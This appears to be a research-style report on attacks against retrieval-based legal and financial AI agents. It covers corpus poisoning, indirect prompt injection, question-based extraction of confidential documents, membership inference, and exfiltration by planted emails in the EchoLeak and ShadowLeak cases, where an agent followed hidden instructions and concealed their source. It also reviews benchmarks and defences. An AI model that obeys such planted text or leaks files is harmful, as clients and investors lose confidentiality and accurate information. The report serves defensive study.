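# Attacks on what legal and financial AI agents retrieve: leaked confidential documents and suppressed warnings

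## What are retrieval-based legal and financial agents, and who can attack them?

A retrieval-based agent is a language model that looks up documents before it answers and can act on what it finds. It answers using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages from a store of documents and the model answers from them. A plain chatbot would answer from what it retained in training. The system is an agent because software around the model gives it tools to run another search, send an email, file a document or place a trade. Law firms use these agents with case files, contracts and court decisions, and investors use them with company filings and news.

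Some financial agents already trade with real money. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts that the stockbroker Robinhood had reported by September 2026. The paper also counts systems that only extract signals from text and figures as financial agents, because trading agents often act on those signals.

Two invented cases illustrate the dangers. In the first, a law firm advises a buyer on the acquisition of a manufacturing company. The firm's assistant can send email. It can also search the contracts and accounts that the seller has uploaded for inspection, the emails between the buyer and the firm, and the lawyers' internal memos on how much the buyer would pay and where its legal position is weak. Leaking those memos would hurt the buyer. In the second case, an investment firm has an analyst agent read a company's annual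 report and write a one-page note on whether to keep the shares. The report includes, deep in its text, a going-concern warning, which is a statement that there is substantial doubt whether the company can stay in business over the coming year. The investors would be harmed if the note omitted this warning.

The emails and memos are privileged documents, which are communications, typically between lawyer and client, that the law protects from compelled disclosure. Lawyers have duties to preserve that protection. The seller's supply contracts are ordinarily not privileged because nobody wrote them to give or obtain legal advice, though the parties may have agreed to keep them confidential.

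The going-concern warning is an example of a risk factor, a statement in a company's filing of something that could harm its business or its investors. For companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the rule is Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements. FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors* (2025) reproduces the text. A company must discuss the "material factors that make an investment in the registrant or offering speculative or risky", the registrant being the company itself. Each risk factor needs its own subcaption. The rule discourages risks that would apply to any company and sends them to the end of the section, and a discussion longer than 15 pages needs a summary of no more than two pages near the front. (Contracts and private reports hold comparable warnings, such as a clause that lets a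 major customer leave if the company changes hands, and the term stretches to those too.)

The SEC amended the item in 2020 (*Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105*) and may do so again. According to Mondaq's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*, the SEC's chairman and the head of its corporation finance division complained in February 2026 that risk-factor sections have become too long and too defensive. National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* lists risk factors as a possible topic of a coming proposal. The length also matters for retrieval, because a search has to pick out the one passage about a current problem from dozens about possible ones.

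### One question, from file to answer

Suppose a portfolio manager asks the analyst agent whether there is any doubt that the company will survive the next year. Most of the work happened before the question arrived, starting with text extraction, in which a program pulled the characters out of the annual report's PDF. The extracted text may differ from what a person sees on the page. It includes text too faint for a reader to notice, and it may omit a warning inside a scanned image unless the program also runs character recognition.

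A second program then split the text into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because short passages are easier to search and the model's prompt has limited room. The splits mostly don't follow the argument, so the sentence about substantial doubt can end up in one passage and the auditor's reasons for it in the next.

An embedding model turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to hundreds or thousands of entries. Training has shaped this model so that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system stores the vectors in an index. When the manager's question comes in, the same model (or a partner trained with it) makes a vector of the question, and the retriever, the component that scores stored passages against a query, compares it with those in the index. A common score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

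cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's vector and p is a passage's vector. The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle, which in practice means the question and passage are unrelated.

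Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with the question at (0.8, 0.6) and the going-concern passage at (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage about bank loans at (1, 0) scores 0.80, and one about the founder's childhood at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. The retriever gives the model only the top-k, meaning the k highest-scoring passages. With k = 2, the model gets the going-concern passage and the one about bank loans.

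Two features of this step matter to an attacker. The score measures how similar a passage is to the question, not whether it is true, official or important. A passage's place in the top-k also depends on how other passages score. If someone adds two passages that score 0.97, the going-concern passage drops to third and the model never receives it, even though its text is unchanged.

Many real systems add a keyword search, or a second model that reranks the first results. A law firm's system should also have a permission filter that removes documents the user isn't allowed to see, and it should do this before the retriever returns anything.

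Software then combines the operator's standing instructions, the manager's question and the selected passages into one prompt. The model writes either an answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that the software carries out. The software adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues. Every email the agent opens and every web page it fetches therefore ends up in the same prompt as the annual report.

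*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into six stages and marks four places where an attacker can act on it. It sorts 64 papers on attacks by the first place each attack touches. In 42 of them the attack is corpus poisoning, in which the attacker adds or alters stored documents before any search takes place so that the retriever or the model goes wrong. In another 16 the attacker tries to extract private knowledge, in 5 the attacker manipulates the retrieval step, and in 1 the attack starts with the model's use of text it has already retrieved. The last count is so low because an attack that plants an instruction in the document store is counted as poisoning, since the planting comes first. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used their own judgment to choose the survey's papers from 552 eligible works, so the counts give a rough idea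 of where researchers have looked but don't show where real attackers act.

### Instructions and documents in one stream of text

A language model takes in its instructions and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and continues that sequence. Developers label the operator's instructions and the retrieved passages, and they train models to give the instructions more weight. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces the extra weight. If a passage from a seller's contract contains a sentence addressed to the firm's assistant, the model has to work out from context that it should examine the sentence, not obey it. The model usually gets this right, but an attacker can exploit the times it fails.

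Security researchers call the exploitation of this weakness prompt injection. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) describes it as mixing trusted and untrusted data in one prompt, and traces its discovery to the security company Preamble, which reported it to OpenAI in May 2022. The programmer Simon Willison named it that year after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Rehberger notes that developers have precise instructions for preventing SQL injection, but he knew of no fix for prompt injection that works every time.

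In direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction, hoping to make the model break its operator's rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants the instruction in a document, email or web page that the model later reads while working for someone else. Early work had assumed that the attacker and the user were the same person. In indirect injection, the attacker never needs access to the system. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's program on one's own computer.

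They also classified the ways attackers deliver such text. Passive delivery means leaving it where a search will find it, on a public page or in a file the target will index. Active delivery means sending it, such as by email to someone whose assistant reads incoming mail. An attacker can also trick users into pasting the text in themselves, or hide it from human readers. In one test, instructions invisible to the person viewing a web page still affected the Bing chatbot summarising the page.

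The paper is best read as the historical source for this class of attack. It demonstrates the attack on Bing's chatbot, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4, but not on any law firm's or investor's system. It shows that the attack was possible and does not try to measure how often it works. Models have improved a great deal since, though apparently not enough to prevent it. Wang and Saxena cite recent tests in which indirect injection still succeeded against GPT-5-class, Claude 4.x and Gemini 3.x models.

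Many attacks on these agents involve no injected instruction. A user may extract the substance of a memo by patiently asking ordinary questions. A false press release may mislead a trading agent just as it would mislead a trader.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Information security has long classified attacks by what they damage. Rehberger uses a dictionary definition of confidentiality, "the fact of private information being kept secret", and defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification". For the law firm's memos, the concern is confidentiality. An attacker may try an extraction attack, a series of queries meant to make the system reproduce its private documents. The attacker may also try exfiltration, the transfer of confidential data to a place the attacker can read, such as an outside mailbox.

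Suppressing the going-concern warning is an attack on integrity. The attacker wants the investment firm to receive a note that looks complete but omits the warning. Suppression means any attack that causes a relevant passage to be missing from the agent's answer, either because the passage didn't reach the top-k or because the model received it and left it out.

The third property is availability, which an attack damages when it makes the system refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions. In Rehberger's example, text planted in an email made Microsoft's Copilot refuse to summarise the email. Suppression is harder to notice than refusal. A user who gets a refusal knows that something is wrong, but a portfolio manager who gets a note that reads smoothly with one paragraph missing has no reason to open the annual report.

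The distinction also affects what researchers can measure. They can detect a leaked memo by comparing the agent's output with the memo, but to detect a missing warning they must first know what a complete answer would have contained. One attack can also cause both kinds of damage. For example, a planted document that makes an assistant email the memos to a stranger breaches confidentiality by corrupting the assistant's behaviour.

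### Four attackers

What an attacker can achieve depends mostly on position. The table gives four positions and what each usually allows.

| Attacker | Can write | Can ask | Can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user with partial access rights, such as a paralegal cleared for the contracts but not for the memos | Questions, and sometimes uploads or notes | Anything, as often as the system allows | Full answers, citations and refusals |
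| A counterparty who supplies documents, such as the seller, or the company that files the annual report | Entire documents that the victim expects and wants to read | Normally nothing | Only what the other side does next, unless the agent can send data out |
| An outsider who can send email or post publicly | Emails, web pages, social-media posts, press releases | Normally nothing | Nothing directly, unless the agent contacts an address the outsider controls |
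| Someone who controls the index or the retriever, such as an administrator, a supplier or an intruder | Stored passages, vectors, scoring and possibly permission settings | Often anything, through test access | The stored text, and often the logs of questions and results |

The paralegal is the only one of the four whose ordinary work consists of asking questions, which makes them the most likely suspect in an extraction attack. Each answer helps the attacker choose the next question. This attacker depends on gaps in the permission filter or on misfiled documents.

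The counterparty is the attacker position most particular to law and finance. Companies in other trades can refuse files from strangers, but a lawyer in an acquisition has asked for the seller's files, and an analyst has to read what a company wrote about itself. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, that adversaries in finance often work through legitimate channels. Documents that a buyer has requested are a clear example. Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on questions the attacker knows beforehand from attacks meant to work on unknown future questions, which are harder to build. A seller's position is also close to the easier case, because buyers' lawyers tend to ask similar questions, such as who can terminate, who is suing and what happens on a change of control.

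An outsider has less information to work with, but an email to a lawyer whose assistant reads the inbox will probably reach the model. A web page has to appear in the search results first. Trading agents seem fairly exposed to attacks through web pages. None of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena examined described both recording where a piece of news came from and checking it against other sources before the agent acts. Commercial products may do better.

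Someone who controls the index doesn't need carefully worded text to attack the agent. An administrator with access to the store can read the memos directly, so confidentiality is lost without involving the model. Integrity is the more interesting target from this position, because a small change to the scoring can push a passage below the retrieval cutoff for every user. An attacker may also gain control remotely. Xu and colleagues list attacks that train a hidden trigger into the retriever, which should concern any firm that downloads its embedding model from an unchecked source.

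### What an attack success rate measures

Studies of these attacks usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, as each study defines that goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows why this rate is not a property of the system being tested. Its examples come from jailbreaking, the practice of talking a chatbot into a forbidden answer, and involve no legal or financial documents, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks on legal and financial agents.

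The number of tries does much of the damage. Many studies count a goal as reached if any one of several attempts succeeds. If a single attempt works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 392, this comes to 0.98. The 392 comes from a real comparison, in which researchers reported that their own method succeeded on 89% of goals against a Llama 2 chat model and an older method on 31%. They had generated 392 responses per goal with their own method and picked the most promising one, but generated only one per goal with the older method. Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own test on a smaller Llama 2 model, without any attack technique. They submitted each forbidden request 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's output more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least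 once. The team that wrote those requests had reported a 31% success rate for a single try.

Goals differ too. The same set of supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the providers' rules prohibits, yet every answer to it raised the score. Retrieval studies have just as much room to define success differently. One team might count a leak when a single sentence of a private file appears in an answer, while another might count one only when the whole file does. A suppression study might check only whether a warning is missing from the top-k results, or also whether it is missing from the final answer, and an attack that does well on the first measure may do poorly on the second.

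Then somebody has to decide whether each attempt succeeded, and that judge is often another language model. If the true success rate is α, the rate that the judge will report on average is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through two systems that are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On one system the judge's mistakes lean towards false alarms (TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.3 fit the figures), and the study would report 60%. On the other they lean towards missed successes, and it would report 46%. A reader would conclude that the second system is safer, and the whole difference would come from the judge.

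An 80% success rate in one paper and a 40% rate in another do not show that the first attack is more effective. Comparisons are more reliable within a single study that uses the same documents, goals, judge and number of tries, though the judge can still err more on one system than on another. The number of tries should also fit the attacker. A paralegal can reword a question many times, so a best-of-many rate describes that attacker fairly well. A seller who uploads one contract is closer to the single-try rate, at least until the assistant has retrieved that contract for many questions.

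## Can someone question an agent into revealing confidential documents?

A paralegal who isn't allowed to open the partners' memos on a deal can still question the law firm's assistant about them. Researchers in a similar position used 300 questions to copy between a third and a half of a small private document store. However, their setup let the retriever search the whole store for any user, which a law firm's system should never do. The risk therefore depends on which documents the system searches for a given user, as well as on how firmly the model refuses.

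### Fetching a passage and getting it repeated

The attacker has to write a question that resembles a document they have never seen, so that a passage from it ranks in the top-k results. They then have to get the model to copy out the passage, when it would normally write a short answer based on it.

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, divide the attacker's message into a retrieval trigger, whose subject steers the search, and an extraction instruction, which asks the model to repeat what it has received. They add a "jailbreak operator", which rewords the instruction so that a model inclined to refuse will comply. The attacker can reuse the reworded instruction but has to change the trigger from query to query.

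These parts can interfere with each other. He and colleagues say general-purpose jailbreaks do poorly here partly because a long instruction about copying can pull the message's vector away from the trigger's subject. Extraction also has a stricter standard for success. A jailbreak usually succeeds if the model produces any forbidden answer, but He and colleagues count a document as extracted only if the copy differs from the original by no more than about a tenth of its characters.

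Their attack starts with triggers on random subjects. Once a document leaks, the attack uses it to write triggers on related subjects, and when these stop revealing anything new, it goes back to random ones. At a law firm, for example, a leaked supply contract might name a factory, and a question about the factory might bring up an environmental report.

### How much can the questions cover?

Suppose a store holds N passages and each query returns k of them at random. A given passage escapes one query with probability 1 − k/N, and it escapes q independent queries with that probability raised to the power q. The expected share of the store that the attacker has seen is therefore

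1 − (1 − k/N)^q

With N = 10,000, k = 5 and q = 2,000, this comes to about 63%. The queries return 10,000 passages in total, as many as the store holds, but many are repeats. Reaching 95% would take about 6,000 queries. After 200 queries, the attacker has seen less than 10% of the store.

Real searches overlap more than random draws. They repeatedly return passages that resemble many questions, and may never return a passage on an unusual subject. The overlap is probably severe in contract archives, because hundreds of agreements contain nearly the same confidentiality and termination clauses. If half of the passages account for 90% of the draws, the same 2,000 queries would cover about 83% of the popular half and 18% of the other half, or 51% of the store. Any such unevenness lowers the estimate. An attacker who learns from earlier answers can recover some of the lost coverage, and in principle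 could do better than random draws.

Even adaptive attacks have extracted much less of a document store than random draws would. He et al. built a store of 1,000 doctor-patient conversations and had the retriever return ten per query. Random draws would have shown 63% of the store after 100 queries and 95% after 300. Their attack extracted 25.5% to 30.4% after 100 queries, depending on the model, and 36.5% to 49.1% after 300. The models refused none of these requests, so most of the shortfall was probably due to the retriever returning the same conversations repeatedly, although an imperfect copy would also have counted as a failure.

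In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the passages retrieved by six attacks were new. Averaged over four collections, the share was only 12% to 61%, depending on the attack. When they made each attack avoid questions similar to its earlier ones, the highest share rose to 72%.

This arithmetic gives a firm some reason to limit the number of queries. A limit of 50 a day would stretch a 2,000-query sweep over 40 days, but it would do little to protect a single memo. The paralegal knows roughly what the memo says, so one question about the buyer's highest price might be enough to put the memo in the top-k. The share of the store extracted is a reasonable measure of harm for a publisher selling access to a database, but a law firm may care far more about a leak of one page.

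Logs are more useful if they record which passages the retriever returned as well as what the user typed. He and colleagues ran two off-the-shelf detectors over their complete attack conversations, and neither flagged any of them. A log of retrieved passages could still show that one user's questions kept bringing up documents from matters that the user doesn't work on. (Such a log needs protection too, since it shows who asked about which deal.)

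### What the 2026 benchmarks found

*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on financial text. It tested six published attacks with 200 queries each. One of its four collections, FiQA, contains public financial questions and answers, so it tests whether a system will copy financial text but not whether it will treat a document as secret. Each attack was scored against an ideal in which every query extracts k passages that no earlier query has extracted. On FiQA, the best attack reached 55% to 67% of that ideal across six models. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1, both of which now have successors, were at the upper end.

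Their results also show that an attacker needs to solve both problems at once. Leakage was close to a simple product:

leakage ≈ share of the ideal that the retriever returned × share of queries on which the model leaked

With one attack on FiQA, the retriever returned 69.4% of the ideal number of new passages, but DeepSeek-V3 leaked on only 13.7% of queries. Multiplying the two gives 9.5%, and Zhang and colleagues measured a total of 8.6%. With the same attack and nearly the same retrieval, GPT-5.1 leaked on 99% of queries, which raised the total to 66.1%. The ranking of the attacks changed from model to model, so a firm learns little from seeing one attack fail on its assistant.

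Across the models they tested, those that scored higher on a standard test of following instructions tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of 0.578. Better models will not necessarily be less safe, because a model that follows instructions well might also be better at following its operator's instruction to keep documents private. He and colleagues found some evidence of this. Against older attacks, the commercial models in their tests generally followed such an instruction better than DeepSeek-V3 did. The correlation alone does not show whose instruction a model follows when the operator and the user disagree.

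In *ALDEN*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) report still higher figures on synthetic financial documents containing invented personal details. Their attack estimates which topics the store covers and spreads its questions across them. With 250 queries retrieving three passages each, it obtained 593 to 702 unique passages, depending on the model, while five older attacks obtained 114 to 525. More than 99% of its queries exposed some personal information.

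At three passages a query, 250 queries can return at most 750 passages, so 702 would be close to the maximum. But the paper's totals including repeats go as high as 1,080 on the same documents, more than those searches could return. The paper may therefore be counting something other than retrieved passages, and its unique counts are better for comparing its attacks with each other than for estimating how much of a real store would leak. The paper also tested old models, including Llama 2.

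Qi and colleagues used no dedicated legal or financial collection, and their closest material was the Enron email archive, which contains real corporate correspondence. One finding matters for firms that convert contracts into a graph of short facts, such as who supplies whom. Attackers got more sensitive information per word from such a graph than from the original text, because the conversion had removed the padding.

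The benchmarks tested several defences, and He and colleagues tested some of the same ones.

| Defence | Tested by | Effect | What remained, or what it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction telling the model not to disclose documents | He and colleagues | Older attacks extracted nothing from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o mini | The adaptive attack still extracted 34% to 49% of the store |
| A check that rejects questions asking for copies | Zhang and colleagues, on FiQA | Leakage fell to 2% of the ideal or less | Requests disguised as harmless tasks brought it back to as much as 60% |
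| A further check that blocks answers too similar to the passages | Zhang and colleagues, on FiQA | Disguised requests reached 30% at most | An attacker can ask for the text in an altered form |
| A minimum similarity between question and passage | Qi and colleagues | A strict minimum stopped nearly all the attacks | Ordinary users also lost many relevant passages |
| Summarising passages before the model answers | He and colleagues | Word-for-word extraction fell from 45.5% to zero | A judging model preferred the resulting answers in only about 20% of comparisons |

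Researchers disagree about whether summarising documents reduces leaks. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced leakage considerably, and Qi and colleagues found that it reduced copying in every attack they tried, but Lyu and colleagues saw little change. The results may differ because the teams counted different things. A summary of a loan application isn't a copy, but it can still include the applicant's name and account number. In tests by He and colleagues, the extracted summaries stayed very close in meaning to the originals, scoring 0.911 out of 1 for similarity. If a memo gives the highest price a client will pay, leaking a good summary of it would do about as much damage as leaking the memo.

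A minimum similarity threshold also looks weaker against a better attacker. When He and colleagues set a threshold that removed about half of the relevant documents, their attack still extracted 24.6% of the store in 100 queries. Qi and colleagues did not include this attack among the six they tested.

### Leaks through ordinary questions

Most of these attacks ask for copies, which a filter can look for. One of the six in Qi and colleagues' benchmark, IKEA (Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack), instead asks questions that a curious user might ask and builds up the content from the answers. The check on incoming questions blocked most of the other attacks but had little effect on IKEA, though IKEA recovered looser paraphrases and much less exact text. In *LeakDojo*, a similar check reduced IKEA's leakage to 0.3%, probably because the *LeakDojo* framework attaches a copying instruction to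 every query, so IKEA's questions no longer look like a curious user's.

An attacker who receives paraphrases must also work out which sentences come from the confidential documents. When an assistant explains a client's termination rights, some sentences come from the client's contract and others from the model's general knowledge of contract law. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for telling them apart. The attacker puts the same question to the retrieval system and to a language model without access to the documents, then compares the two answers sentence by sentence. A sentence with no close match in the second answer probably came from the documents. A small classifier, trained on examples the researchers labelled, makes the final decision.

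On a mixed collection of questions about law, finance and healthcare, the method found 77% to 83% of the sentences that came from the documents. On the Enron emails, which cover narrower subjects, it found 91% to 94%. These percentages measure how well an attacker can identify which sentences in an answer came from the documents, not what share of the store leaked, so they aren't comparable with the figures from *LeakDojo*. The mixed collection was public, and the main results don't separate law from finance. A client's contract might be easier to pick out than a public text because its particular terms are unlike anything in the plain model's training data, but the experiment didn't test that.

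A longer conversation gives the questioner more chances. In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) simulated a hospital's agent answering an insurer's questions about a claim. The agent had the patient's whole record and instructions on which items it could share. Family medical history was off limits. A second language model played the insurer's verifier and tried to obtain that history over up to 100 turns, adjusting its approach after each reply.

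The attack succeeded for 13 of 20 patients when it planned several steps ahead, and for 15 of 20 when it planned only the next question. Human readers found one more leak in each of these two sets that the automated judge had missed. Two earlier attacks succeeded for 3 and 11 patients. With only 20 patients, the difference between 13 and 15 means little. The size of the attacking model seemed to matter more, as the multi-step version succeeded for 11 patients with a small model and 18 with a large one.

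The agent could also reveal a fact without stating it. In one conversation it mentioned a prescription for an antidepressant, and the attacker correctly inferred that the patient had depression. When the target was mental health, the attacker inferred the right condition for 70% of patients. It also guessed wrongly for every patient who had no such condition, apparently because it mistook general talk about depression for a hint. Someone using this method on a law firm's assistant would probably infer both true and false information, and might not be able to tell which was true.

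The scenario resembles a legal or financial negotiation, in which the other side has reason to keep asking questions. But the experiment had no retrieval step, and the only barrier was an instruction to the model. A hospital could avoid much of the problem by giving the claims agent a record without the family history.

### Learning only that a document exists

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular document is in the agent's document store, without necessarily obtaining any of its text. This can be serious when the document concerns a planned merger. Someone who learns that a law firm holds a draft agreement to buy a listed company could buy that company's shares before the announcement, even without knowing the agreement's terms. The shares tend to rise when the news comes out, because a buyer usually pays more than the current share price.

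He and colleagues describe several forms of the attack. In the simplest, the attacker asks the model whether a given text appears in its context. In another, the attacker compares the system's answer with the suspected document and treats close similarity as a sign that the document is there. A stealthier form uses natural questions that the system could answer well only if it had the document. One recent method also tries to correct for similar documents that the retriever returns instead of the suspected one.

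The attacker needs a candidate document to test. Chen and colleagues consider this a severe limit, since an outsider rarely has an exact copy of a private file. A merger agreement may be an easier target than most documents, because the attacker can guess the companies' names and the agreement's standard form. In the studies that He and colleagues and Chen and colleagues describe, researchers don't appear to have tested such guesses on a law firm's files, so we don't know how well they would work.

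Even an unreliable test can be worth something. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 2% chance that a company is about to receive an offer. The trader's test says "yes" in 80% of cases where the firm has a merger file and in 5% of cases where it has none. After one "yes", the probability is

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25

The trader's chance of having found a real deal has risen from one in 50 to about one in four. The answer is still more likely to be a false alarm, but a trader who spreads money over several such companies doesn't need to be right every time.

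Refusals can also reveal that a confidential matter exists, for example if the assistant replies "I can't discuss that matter" about one company and "I found nothing" about another. The two replies need to be identical, and the delay before them should be similar. Code names for deals help a little because a search for the company's real name may miss the files, but the agreement itself normally has to name the parties.

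### Was the model tricked, or did nobody check the user's rights?

Suppose the paralegal obtains a memo they shouldn't see. In one case, the retriever fetches the memo, and the paralegal persuades the model to disclose it even though the operator told the model to keep it private. In another, the paralegal asks a plain question and the assistant answers it from the memo, because the assistant searches under its own account, which can read everything, and no part of the system checks who is asking. This second failure would occur even if the model followed every instruction.

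A third possibility is that the paralegal already had permission, because somebody once shared the partners' folder with the whole office. Overly broad access may cause no problems for years if nobody knows where to look, but a search assistant finds the folder as soon as someone asks about its contents. An investigator can tell these cases apart by checking whether the user could have opened the file directly, then asking the assistant the same question in plain words.

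The extraction benchmarks mostly measure the first kind of failure. He et al., for example, assume that the system searches the entire store to answer an ordinary user's questions. If a permission filter removed the memos before the search, no wording of a question could retrieve them. The percentages therefore apply to documents that the system lets the attacker retrieve. They are most relevant to a customer copying a paid database, an employee copying files in bulk before leaving, and any system that relies on the model to withhold confidential information from some of its users.

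Security researchers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own greater rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues applied the idea to Microsoft's Copilot in *ConfusedPilot* (2024). Some of their attacks relied on planted documents, but they also showed that secret data could leak through the retrieval cache, which keeps copies of material the system has already fetched. A cached copy can remain available after an administrator has deleted the original or restricted access to it, so a check on the original does not prevent the leak.

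*ConfusedPilot* is now mainly of historical interest because it describes how one product behaved in 2024. Since then, researchers have moved from demonstrating single leaks to counting leaks across many models and defences. A short instruction to the model stopped many of the older attacks. Newer attacks adjust their wording until the model complies, and He and colleagues' version needed fewer than 16 trial queries on average against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The access check is no less important than before.

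Evidence of leaks outside the laboratory comes mostly from custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and uploaded files. A study cited by He and colleagues found leaked files in 618 of 1,331 custom GPTs. The 3,645 exposed files included a bank's internal audit records. Whoever uploaded those records may have assumed that users would see only the GPT's answers. He and colleagues also report that the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has warned that unauthorised users may extract confidential information from retrieval systems connected to sensitive files.

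Law firms have a particular reason to check access before the search. A firm may represent two rival companies and bar each client's team from the other's files. If the assistant searches both sets of files, a lawyer on one team could receive the other client's strategy in answer to an innocent question.

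## Can a planted document make an agent send confidential material out?

An outsider can write a document that makes an agent send out files the outsider couldn't open. In 2025 researchers did this to Microsoft's Copilot with a single email. Checking the user's access rights before the search stops a paralegal from retrieving files they aren't allowed to read, but it doesn't stop this attack, because the user is allowed to read everything that leaks.

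### What the attack needs

The leak can happen only if the agent reads text that an outsider wrote, can reach confidential data and can send data out. The law firm's assistant in the acquisition meets all three conditions, since it searches the seller's contracts, can open the internal memos and can send email. Removing any one of them stops the leak. For example, if the assistant couldn't open the memos, a planted contract could still mislead it but couldn't make it send them. On the third condition, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) similarly points out that a model on a computer cut off from the network can't send anything to an attacker, even if someone has trained it to try.

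Email is the most obvious way for an agent to send confidential material out, but an agent that can only read web pages can also leak it. When the agent opens a page, it sends the page's address to the site's server, and whoever runs the site can read any data in that address. An app that loads an image can leak data the same way.

Suppose the buyer's lawyer asks the assistant to summarise the seller's newest contracts, and one of them contains an instruction to send the firm's memos on price to an outside address. The permission filter lets the retriever return the memos because the lawyer may read them. The mail system allows the email because the lawyer's account may send email. Both checks work correctly, but neither checks whether the lawyer wanted the email sent.

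This is the confused-deputy problem again, but limiting the assistant to the user's own rights doesn't solve it, because the assistant already has exactly the lawyer's rights. The seller has none, but can use the lawyer's by writing a sentence that the model follows. The permission filter still limits the damage, because an assistant can leak only what its user can read. A senior partner's assistant is therefore a better target than a junior lawyer's.

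The seller also gets another attempt each time a question retrieves the planted contract. These attempts probably help less than independent ones would, because a sentence that fails once will often fail again.

### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's emails and files. The security company Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the chain of events in *EchoLeak*.

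An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about internal matters, its search retrieves the email along with company documents. Copilot follows the instructions and puts sensitive details from those documents into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's app automatically loads the image, which sends the details to the outsider's server. The outsider also instructs Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee has no sign that it influenced the answer.

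Microsoft had three safeguards against several of these steps, but the attack got past them all. A prompt-injection guard scanned incoming text, a filter removed outside links from answers, and the app could load images only from approved sites.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click on anything. The attack only works if the victim asks Copilot something that retrieves the email.

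Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. EchoLeak shows that the attack worked on a widely used product, though that product was a general office assistant. Researchers have also found an injection flaw in Vincent, an assistant made for lawyers.

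ShadowLeak, an attack that the security company Radware disclosed in September 2025, also began with a planted email. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that browses the web and can read a user's Gmail if the user connects it. The email led the agent to collect personal details from the mailbox and use its own browsing tool to send them to an outside address. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published its findings.

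In EchoLeak, the user's own app made the request that carried the data, so a restriction in the app could in principle have blocked it. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer could not have seen it leave by watching its own network. No image had to appear on anyone's screen, either. A law firm that lets an outside provider's agent read its mail depends on that provider to notice such a leak and to limit where the agent can send data.

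### Attacks on a simulated law firm and brokerage

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents obey planted instructions, which single flaws don't show. It uses simulated workplaces covering 14 fields, with working copies of services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. The benchmark has 2,806 ordinary tasks, 1,878 in which the user is the attacker, and 1,998 in which an honest user assigns a normal job but a third party has tampered with something the agent relies on. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see, for example, whether a confidential email reached an outsider. This avoids much of the error of having a language model judge the results.

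They tested four agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. The table gives the percentage of third-party attacks that succeeded.

| Framework | Model | All 14 fields | Finance | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0 | 35.9 | 58.1 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7 | 40.4 | 66.2 |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7 | 60.0 | 56.3 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2 | 7.1 | 26.6 |
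| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.6 | 9.5 |
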